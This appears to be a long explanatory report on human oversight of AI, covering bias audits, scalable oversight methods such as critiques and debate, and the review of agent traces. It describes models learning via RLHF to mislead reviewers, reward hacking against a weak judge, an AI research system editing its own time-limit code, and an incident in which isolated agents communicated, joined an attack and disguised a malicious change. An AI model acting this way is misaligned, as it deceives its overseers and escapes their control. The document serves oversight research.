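Auditors need to search separately for features that stand in for a protected trait. A feature matters if it is more common in one group and changes the output. Suppose 30% of the women's CVs and 5% of the men's show a career break, and a break lowers the chance of being shortlisted by 20 points. Breaks then account for 0.25 × 20 = 5 points of the ten-point gap. An auditor can estimate the effect on the output by removing the break from many CVs and running them again, or by averaging the feature attributions over many cases. *Clinician-informed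 XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support* recommends combining such averages with measures like disparate impact and equalized odds. It also warns that the features behind correct and incorrect predictions can overlap, so a list of influential features doesn't by itself show where the errors come from.

### When nobody records the group

Calculating any of the rates above requires knowing which group each person belongs to. Employers often don't ask about ethnicity, religion or disability, and EU data protection law restricts the use of such data. Employers can ask applicants to volunteer the information, but those who answer may differ from those who don't.

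Overseers can also guess each person's group from names and addresses, but wrong guesses make a real gap look smaller. Suppose two groups are equally large, with selection rates of 30% and 20%, and the guess is right for 80% of people in each. The people labelled as the first group then have a selection rate of 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 20% = 28%, and those labelled as the second have a rate of 22%. The apparent gap falls from ten percentage points to six, and detecting it takes about 810 people per label instead of 290. If the guesses are less accurate for some kinds of applicant, the estimate can be wrong in other ways too.

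Paired tests avoid this problem because the auditor assigns the trait. They can show that a tool reacts to a name, but not how the tool treats real applicants.

### Clinicians and a biased diagnostic model

Regulators have hoped that explanations would let people catch bias without such counting, by showing in a single case that the system relied on the wrong thing. Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023) tested this on clinicians in 13 US states in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, the 457 participants each read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. They judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

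The clinicians saw two patients without AI help, six with an AI's predictions, and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six predictions came from deliberately biased models. One of these models gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the areas on the X-ray that the model had relied on. For the biased models, the heatmaps marked irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is a sign of age.

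| | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians' baseline diagnostic accuracy was 73%. Biased predictions lowered it far more than standard predictions raised it, and the heatmaps recovered little of the loss. Without heatmaps, most of the loss was in specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed diseases that patients didn't have.

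The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* quotes Jabbour's view that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A highlighted collarbone reveals bias only to someone who realises that the model is inferring the patient's age from it. The study did not test telling clinicians directly that the model overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients over 80, which an audit by age group would have shown. It was also an online survey about written cases, and its participants were younger than average.

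### Recruiters and lenders who knew about the bias

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) did tell people about the bias. They recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, each of whom chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times. The applicants were 528 real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals' pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed.

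One group decided alone. A second had advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "fair" AI that used neither. The researchers told the second group that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed the generic AI's grades for every applicant, so a participant could see a double minus next to "Female".

Participants followed the generic AI's advice as much as the fair AI's. Working alone, they had favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians.

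Participants did not follow either AI closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The advice still reversed the direction of gender discrimination, though an organisation that looked at this agreement rate would conclude that its staff were thinking for themselves.

In follow-up interviews with 13 of the participants, professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on how their decisions turned out. They had been warned about a bias but not told what to do about it, which may be one reason the warning had no effect. They also had a financial reason to ignore it, because following either AI completely would have earned most of them significantly more.

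### Copying a bias between equal candidates

In the Joint Research Centre's study, the applicants in a pair differed in many ways. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) removed the differences in quality. They asked 528 people in the United States to screen CVs for 16 occupations and analysed 1,526 of these screenings. In each one, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates, all of them men. Two were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, so anyone paying attention had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

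Participants made their first choice without AI and then saw recommendations with different amounts of bias. These are the results for well-paid occupations:

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
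| Only white candidates recommended | 100% | 90% |
| No white candidates recommended | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied a moderate bias almost exactly. They slightly resisted an extreme one but still followed it about 90% of the time. The moderate bias was realistic because the researchers took it from the behaviour of three language models on the same kind of task.

Each of these choices was defensible, because when four candidates are equally good, any three make a reasonable shortlist, and following the AI is a sensible way to break the tie. The recommendations affected even participants who called them poor. For well-paid jobs, these participants' rate of favouring white candidates was about 45 points lower when the AI recommended no white candidates than when they had no AI.

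When people took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before the screening, their choices seemed to shift by about 13 points towards candidates who did not fit the stereotype. None of the direct comparisons was statistically significant, so this result is at most a reason to study such tests further.

In an article for Brookings, the researchers conclude that people can't adequately identify and mitigate AI bias. Their experiment supports a narrower claim about recruiters using a tool in the ordinary way. No one told participants to look for bias, and they saw only three sets of recommendations, so they had little chance of noticing a pattern. The experiment doesn't show what an overseer could do with selection rates by race.

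### Bias that overseers add

A system can also treat two groups alike and still lead to unequal decisions, because people use its outputs differently for each group. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, studied this with risk assessments used to decide whether to free defendants before trial. Online participants predicted how risky each defendant was, and some saw a statistical model's score. The scores led participants to raise their risk estimates more for Black defendants and to lower them more for white defendants.

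To measure such an effect, researchers compare people who see the score with people who don't, separately for each group. Suppose people who don't see the score estimate a 40% risk for similar Black and white defendants, and the model's score is 50% for both. If people who see the score estimate 47% for Black defendants and 43% for white defendants, they have moved seven tenths of the way to the score for Black defendants but only three tenths for white defendants. Testing the model alone would not reveal this difference, because its scores are the same for both groups.

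A later paper by the same researchers, *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2020), raises the possibility that scores lead people to give more weight to risk and less to other values, such as a defendant's liberty. A group with higher average scores would then receive unfavorable decisions more often, even if everyone interpreted the scores the same way.

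*Selective overriding* means rejecting an AI's outputs more readily for one group than for another. An organisation can detect it by recording the direction of every override. Suppose an AI shortlists exactly a quarter of the applicants in each of two groups, and recruiters then change some of its decisions:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 400 |
| Shortlisted by the AI | 100 | 100 |
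| AI rejections that recruiters reverse | 30 of 300 | 6 of 300 |
| AI selections that recruiters reverse | 10 of 100 | 26 of 100 |
| Final shortlist | 120 (30%) | 80 (20%) |

When recruiters overrode the AI, they usually helped applicants in group A and hurt those in group B, and together these overrides created the gap described at the start of this section. The bias isn't visible in the override rates, which were similar at 10% of the AI's decisions on group A and 8% of those on group B.

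The table doesn't prove that the recruiters were prejudiced, because they may have known things about the applicants that the AI did not. To test for prejudice, an organisation can check whether the overrides were right equally often in both groups, or estimate each recruiter's threshold for rejecting the AI's selections separately for each group. It can also apply the paired test to people by giving different recruiters the same file under different names.

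The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants overrode the fair AI to favour the kinds of applicant they preferred. But they also found that these preferences had about the same influence whether participants used the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI.

Overrides can also reduce disparities, though this depends on the baseline. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied workers who screened calls to a child-maltreatment hotline with the help of a risk score that was sometimes miscalculated because of a technical fault. The workers did not override the score differently across groups. Their decisions showed smaller disparities than the score alone would have produced, because they also relied on other information, but the disparities were no smaller than before the tool was introduced.

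### Reviewing cases and totals separately

These results support giving the two kinds of review to different people. Systemic overseers, as Gaube and colleagues call them, can monitor group fairness across days or weeks of decisions. Ten recruiters who each review 40 applicants a month together review 580 in about six weeks, while one recruiter would need more than 14 months. The systemic overseer can also compare recruiters with one another and with the AI, which no recruiter can do from their own cases.

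Knowing the rates doesn't tell a recruiter which decisions to change. If a fair tool would shortlist 30 of 100 women and this one shortlists 20, about ten of the 80 women it rejected should have been on the list. A recruiter who knows only this and reverses a rejection at random has a one in eight chance of picking one of them. Recruiters might also start adding women just to even out the numbers, which replaces one kind of unequal treatment with another. The better remedy is to find the feature that causes the gap, correct the tool, and review the rejected files that contain that feature.

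The two reviewers still depend on each other. The systemic overseer may see that women with career breaks do badly but not know whether breaks matter for the job, which the recruiters can explain. If nobody tells the recruiters about the pattern, they will go on trusting the tool.

The main objection to reviewing totals is that it comes too late for the people already affected. By the time 290 women have applied, about 29 of them have lost a place on the shortlist, and the employer may have filled the jobs. Gaube and colleagues describe this kind of oversight as preventing future harm.

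An organisation can shorten the delay by accepting more false alarms. If it looks only for a disadvantage to women and accepts investigating one fair tool in five, it needs about 105 applicants per group instead of 290, and about ten or eleven women lose a place before the alarm. Checking the figures repeatedly as they come in also helps, but each check then needs a stricter standard, because five checks at the 5% level raise the overall chance of a false alarm to about 14%.

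Paired tests can find some biases before anyone applies. They should cover the overseers as well as the tool, since a fair tool can still lead to unfair decisions. Where a delay does little harm, an employer can hold back rejections until someone has reviewed the whole batch. A hospital can't wait that long to treat patients in respiratory failure, so its practical options for them are to test the model before use and to give the clinician a specific warning, for instance that the model overdiagnoses pneumonia in people over 80.

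## Judging answers the overseer could not have produced

A recruiter who learns that a hiring tool penalises career breaks can reopen the rejected files and judge them herself. But when an AI system writes a long program, a mathematical proof or a summary of a field the overseer has never studied, the overseer may be unable to work out the right answer even with plenty of time. She then has to judge the system's answer without one of her own to compare it with, and a wrong answer from a capable system can look as good as a right one.

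Developers use people's judgements to train models, so errors in those judgements can affect how the models behave. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a *reward model* learns to predict the ratings, and developers adjust the original model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. If raters approve wrong answers that sound convincing, training can make the model more convincing without making it more accurate. *Scalable oversight* is the search for ways to supervise systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

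### Reviewers who approved more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared how well people judged a model's outputs before and after RLHF training. In one task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They saw the passage, the model's answer and its argument for that answer. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

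| | Wrong outputs approved, before and after training | Mistaken judgements overall, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model based on ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, reward model based on general chatbot ratings | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The model's own accuracy barely changed. In the first row, reviewers did worse than chance. They still made an effort, using the full three minutes both times and spending slightly longer on the programs after the model was trained. But the trained model's invented quotations and statistics were more believable, and it contradicted itself less. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test a reviewer wrote.

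In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll doubt that ordinary RLHF would have this effect. They found that the training software had cut the passages so short that the model could not have found the answers to about 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model was not given the passages, so it could reward only how an argument sounded. When they used a newer model and the full passages to rerun the version based on general chatbot ratings, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming task, where the software had also cut off about a third of the problems.

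This objection is about how the model came to write convincing wrong answers. Even so, reviewers with the passage in front of them approved about two thirds of those answers. The study is therefore good evidence that people miss such errors under time pressure, but weak evidence of how often normal training produces them.

### Written critiques

An overseer who can't find an error may still recognise it when someone points it out. An organisation can therefore give a second model the task and the answer and ask it to list any problems. The overseer receives the answer and the list, and checks each alleged problem. If one alleged problem is that a program crashes when it receives an empty list, for example, she can run the program on an empty list.

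Saunders and colleagues (2022) tried this on summaries of texts. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) used code into which people had inserted bugs. Two model critics, ChatGPT and a version of it trained to write critiques (CriticGPT), found many more of these bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers were the contractors who normally rated ChatGPT's answers. They took a median of 50 minutes per task, but some lacked the specialist knowledge it required, so better programmers might have narrowed the gap.

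Critics also invent problems, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes in its summary of both studies. When most answers are right, even a moderate rate of false alarms can produce more complaints about right answers than wrong ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 programs are wrong, and a critic reports a serious problem in 90% of the wrong programs and 30% of the right ones. The overseer then gets 330 complaints, but only 45 of them, about one in seven, concern wrong programs.

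If the overseer can test each complaint, the false ones only waste her time. Otherwise, she must either reject 285 good programs or ignore a critic that is usually wrong. A critique therefore helps most when it names a fault she can reproduce, while a complaint that a proof "lacks rigour" is almost no help.

### Debate before a judge

The author of an answer may have a good reply to a critique. Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two AI systems should argue in front of a judge:

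1. Each debater gets one of two opposing answers to defend.
2. Both present their arguments.
3. Each reads the other's arguments and responds, for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The judge reads the exchange and chooses an answer.

Developers can then train the debaters by rewarding whichever one wins. The human judge considers their arguments instead of exploring the whole subject. Developers hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. A debater who falsely claims that a drug is safe for everyone has to keep the whole story consistent, while the opponent needs to quote only one sentence from the trial report, showing that the trial excluded patients with kidney disease. The judge can check that sentence without knowing any pharmacology.

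Early results on debate were mixed (summarised in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, short debates did not help judges. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that, without such a hidden text, judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered the question themselves.

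Two more recent studies used human judges and gave them no privileged access to the truth. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. The debaters, two copies of GPT-4o, could cite reference sources and be questioned by the judges. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 for debates on little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

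Both studies compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. These are the shares of judges' answers that were right:

| | Before and after a debate | Before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

The single adviser in Rahman and colleagues' study was dangerous because judges followed it too readily. When it contradicted them, they switched to its answer 75% of the time if it was right and 51% of the time if it was wrong. Judges with mainstream views went from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of sessions with the adviser, compared with 9% of debates.

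The gain in Carro and colleagues' study is uncertain. The debate group happened to start well below 50%, and people who guess twice tend to score closer to 50% the second time. The reported percentages also imply fewer than 100 judges in each group, so the nine-point gap between the groups' final scores could be due to chance. After the debate, judges were right only slightly more often than if they had guessed.

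Combining independent verdicts from several judges, with more weight given to confident judges, helped more, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the case after the debate added nothing. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those from judges who put their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. An organisation could therefore send the less confident verdicts to a specialist.

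A single adviser that is wrong half the time is probably not a fair comparison, because most people who consult a model let it give its best answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people with various kinds of structured help did no better overall than people who consulted a frontier model in this way. The researchers knew of no published test with human judges in which any oversight method had beaten such a model.

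If a model is right 90% of the time and an overseer gets 70% of debates right, she would do better to accept the model's own answer. Debate makes more sense when she has reason to think the model might argue for a falsehood, because its accuracy on ordinary questions is then a poor guide to whether it is right on this one. The experiments with a single adviser, which resemble that situation, suggest that debate gives some protection against a misleading system. But an organisation that uses debate might make worse decisions whenever the system is honest.

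### Whether persuasion defeats the truth

Exposing a lie doesn't help if the judge doesn't recognise it as a lie. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to worry that judges may not. The researchers measured how far people's views moved in 18,978 text conversations with an AI or a human, most of them about a political issue in the UK. AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. In another experiment, people who talked to an AI gave 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than people who talked to professional fundraisers.

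The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate. Listeners were barely more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up when more of the claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

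Defenders of debate can fairly reply that these listeners heard only one side. They were more like the judges with a single adviser than like judges in a debate, where an equally fluent opponent could have pointed out the false claims. Policy questions also often have no right answer, so a change of opinion isn't necessarily a mistake. And when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But that later decline does little to protect an overseer, who may approve a release or a payment within minutes of reading the argument.

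An opponent can also call a true claim false, leaving the judge to decide whom to believe. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether style affects that decision. They had two AI debaters argue over who was guilty in detective stories with known solutions. They then rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or repeated appeals to early information. Among 369 judges, these changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect.

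The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so an average debater's rhetoric may sway judges less. Only one side used the tactics, and their effects might partly cancel out if both sides did. The result shows that judges respond to something other than the truth, but not that liars win debates. A debater trained to win could learn to exploit that weakness.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve maths problems and rewarded it when a weaker AI judge accepted its solution. Trained alone, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When a critic tried to convince the judge that each solution was wrong, the judge remained good at telling right solutions from wrong ones for much longer. The model's peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it.

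In early runs, however, the critic learned to write longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. As a result, the judge rejected correct solutions along with wrong ones. Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle flaw.

No people judged these solutions, but Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that a word limit would help human judges too. The limit would have to apply to both sides, because an AI in their study made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and no opponent can answer that many in 150 words.

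### Splitting a problem into checkable parts

Decomposition divides the work of judging an answer among several people. Suppose an AI concludes that a bridge can carry heavier lorries. The organisation, or another model, breaks the argument into questions, such as whether the beam dimensions match the drawings, whether the formula suits this type of beam, and whether the arithmetic is right. Each checker receives one question and the material needed to answer it. A clerk can compare the dimensions with the drawings, and an engineer needs to check only the formula.

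Small errors in checking add up over many parts. Suppose an argument has 20 steps, and checkers catch 90% of faulty steps but also reject 2% of sound ones. The chance that they reject at least one step of an entirely correct argument is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

If two independent checkers must both reject a step for it to count as failed, this falls to 0.8%, but they catch only 81% of faulty steps. Independence is also hard to achieve if both checkers have the same training or use the same AI tool.

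The AI can also split the problem incorrectly. If it leaves out wind, every question about the bridge can have a correct answer and the conclusion can still be false. None of the checkers would notice, because each sees only one part. Someone who understands bridges still has to confirm that the parts together are enough to support the conclusion.

According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the evidence for supervising individual steps comes mainly from mathematics and code, where many steps can be verified on their own. In open-ended work, they often can't be. The evidence also mostly concerns models that learn to score steps, so it doesn't show how many errors people would catch. According to the review, it is too early to say whether supervising steps is better than debate for AI agents in everyday use. The next section covers further problems with checking the steps an agent has actually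 taken.

### Training a model to be easier to check

Developers can also train the model itself to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, call this quality *legibility*. Their method trains three kinds of model in repeated rounds:

- A small *verifier* learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
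- A "helpful" *prover* learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
- A "sneaky" prover learns to write wrong solutions that fool the verifier.

The sneaky prover keeps finding weaknesses in the verifier, and later training makes the verifier harder to fool. The helpful prover therefore has to write solutions that a less capable but suspicious reader can follow. An overseer reads only the solution, without a critique or debate.

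During training, people with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions, although the training had used a small model as the reader. They became less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's solutions. The same process can therefore make a model's errors easier or harder to see, depending on what the developer rewards. An overseer can't tell from a clearly written solution which kind of model wrote it.

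The verifier also has to learn from solutions that someone already knows to be right or wrong, so developers can't apply the method directly to questions nobody can answer. They have to hope that a model trained on known problems will keep writing clearly on harder ones.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

An overseer can judge some mathematical claims and computer programs without following the argument for them. The author, who may be an AI, writes the claim and its proof in a formal language such as Lean. A program called a proof checker then tests whether every step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and the earlier steps. Persuasive writing has no effect on the checker, and the reader needs no more trust to accept a proof of 10,000 lines than a proof of ten.

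If a correctly working checker accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from its assumptions. The overseer still has to decide whether the formal statement matches what she meant. Suppose she wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and the formal statement is that the output is in ascending order for every input. A useless program that always returns an empty list could have a valid proof of this, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The statement should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

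A statement that looks right to a mathematician may mean something different in the proof checker Lean because of how Lean defines its terms. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers (the whole numbers from zero upwards), because natural numbers can't be negative. A claim can also rest on an assumption that nothing satisfies, such as that a number is both even and odd. Anything can be proved about such a number, because none exists.

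A reviewer of such a proof needs the formal statement, its definitions and a list of its assumptions, which are often much shorter than the proof. She can test the statement on cases where she knows the answer, such as whether a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. She can also ask someone who hasn't seen the original claim to explain the formal statement in ordinary language, then compare that explanation with the original claim. An explanation by the AI that wrote the proof is less reliable, since the AI may describe the intended claim even if the formal statement is weaker.

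Few overseers can read a formal language, and most of the outputs they review, such as a diagnosis or a shortlist, have no formal statement to prove. Sometimes part of the problem can be stated formally. For example, a proof could establish that the software in an insulin pump never gives more than a set maximum dose, whatever reading it receives. The doctor would still have to decide whether that maximum is safe for the patient and check that the sensor is measuring the patient's blood sugar correctly.

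## Reviewing what an agent did and the reasoning it wrote down

Many AI systems are now *agents*, meaning language models that can use tools to edit files, run programs, browse websites and send messages. An agent chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one. Its overseer has to judge a long series of actions as well as the final result, and some of those actions have already had effects by the time she reviews them.

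She may have four records of the work, each incomplete. The plan lists what the agent intends to do, but not what it decides later. Permission requests show single actions before the agent takes them, often without their effects. The *trace* is the stored record of the agent's steps (messages, tool calls, results and written reasoning), but it doesn't show what the agent failed to look for. The final report is the agent's own summary and omits most of the actions.

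### Between the goal and the result

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, calls the difference between what a user asks for and what an agent does the *goal-plan-execution gap*. An agent can misread the goal when it makes the plan, or make a sound plan and then depart from it.

A computational biology laboratory tests agents on routine research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies. Instead, it used one fly's data for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the agent's results fell within the permitted margin and the test marked them correct. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. On another group of flies,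 the same shortcut could have given a wrong answer that looked just as tidy.

Their other example is the AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When its experiments ran over a time limit, the system tried to edit the code that set the limit instead of making the experiments faster. An overseer would want to know this even if the results were right.

A long series of actions also gives errors more chances to enter. If an agent takes 59 actions and gets each one right 99% of the time, the chance that it makes no error at all is

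0.99⁵⁹ ≈ 55%

Agents notice and repair some of their own errors, so fewer than 45% of such runs end badly. But the overseer can't assume that a run is sound just because almost every step is sound.

Checking the steps can take far longer than reading the answer. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to name which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The answer is just two city names, but the agents exchanged 90 messages to reach it. Those messages total 7,230 words and take about half an hour to read.

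### More work than people can review

Programmers usually submit changes to shared software as *pull requests*, which a colleague can review before the changes take effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that set its developers a public target for output. The developers doubled their number of pull requests after about nine months of using AI. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so they had not met the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Unless reviewers speed up as much as authors, each line gets less attention or more pull requests wait for review.

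Some evidence suggests that review is becoming less common in public software projects, but it is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured the share of pull requests in AI projects that had a formal review by someone other than the author. The share stayed at about 80% for pull requests without signs of AI use and was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with such signs. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very active people seem to account for it. Among contributors whom the study calls "fleet operators", the share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

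*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI closed without explicit review. Developers with little responsibility for the code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members of the project. But formal reviews are only a rough measure of attention, because a reviewer can approve a change without reading it, or discuss it thoroughly in a meeting that leaves no record.

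Keeping an agent's work short helps keep it reviewable. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 86 deployed agent systems found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the work.

### How investigators read 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how three outside researchers tried to establish what had happened.

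The researchers spent six days at OpenAI with more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A token is a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, so a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read a transcript of a million tokens and about 36 working years to read 1,300 of that length.

AI agents therefore did most of the reading. The researchers used roughly $400,000 of computing credits to run GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which often directed other agents. These agents looked for patterns and picked out a few passages for the researchers to read. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model.

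The researchers also had to check whether the record was complete. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. This search would miss agents that left none of the expected signs. OpenAI later added a broader set of agents that had used the main message board. The researchers then picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, although most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity.

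The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. With these estimates, they could plot the topics of the messages by hour and see when the agents switched projects. But the record was not fully reliable, because more than 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had faked in small experiments.

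People had difficulty spot-checking the analysis, because a message meant little without its context and the reading agents produced over a thousand pages. One reading agent missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In a third case, an agent under investigation had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under an innocent description, and the reading agent's write-up did not make the malice and deception clear. When the researchers asked a different reading agent to review the episode, it suggested that the write-up had been too harsh, since the other agents had approved the change.

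METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The researchers saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they could not rule it out. They say an investigation like this would have been impossible in the time available without AI help.

Their experience suggests that an overseer who delegates the reading also needs to read parts of the record at random, as the researchers did with the 100 messages. An overseer who checks only the passages that the reading agent chose may find that the agent misread something, but not that it skipped something.

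### Approving the plan

Overseers can prevent errors most easily before an agent acts. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that an agent show its plan first, ask for confirmation before unusual or irreversible steps, and let the user pause it or take over. It also recommends that agents prefer actions a person can undo, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email.

Approving a plan works well for catching a misread goal, but less well for catching choices that come up along the way. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a technology company use a web-browsing agent whose plan they could edit before it started. One task was to calculate a family's savings from annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. Most often, the agent could not find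 the price for a child and estimated one, and only half of the users affected noticed. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, which affects the price. Users could not have caught these choices in the plan, because the agent made them only after it reached the website.

The evidence suggests that an agent's departures from its plan are a poor warning sign. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. In sessions with a recognisable plan, the agents dropped about 28% of the planned steps. Developers were no more likely to change the code later when the agent had departed further from its plan (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). Agents probably abandon many steps for good reasons, such as finding that a file doesn't need changing, so an alert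 for every departure would mostly report harmless ones.

### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

While working, the system can ask the overseer to allow or deny individual actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment with three arrangements. In the first, the user decides on every action. In the second, the agent asks only when it is unsure whether an action fits the request. In the third, the user writes standing rules in advance, and the agent follows them or asks.

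An agent that asks permission for every action can cause *approval fatigue*, in which people approve requests out of habit or to make them stop. If an agent asks 200 times in a session and each careful review takes 15 seconds, the user spends 50 minutes on approvals, nearly all of them for harmless actions. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. A long run of approvals is therefore poor evidence that a user trusts the agent, and a system that asks less often because of it may be responding to fatigue.

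Some users turn off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents working on users' files, and found that a failure of user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. These reports can't show how often either problem occurs, because nobody reports the sessions in which automatic approval did no harm.

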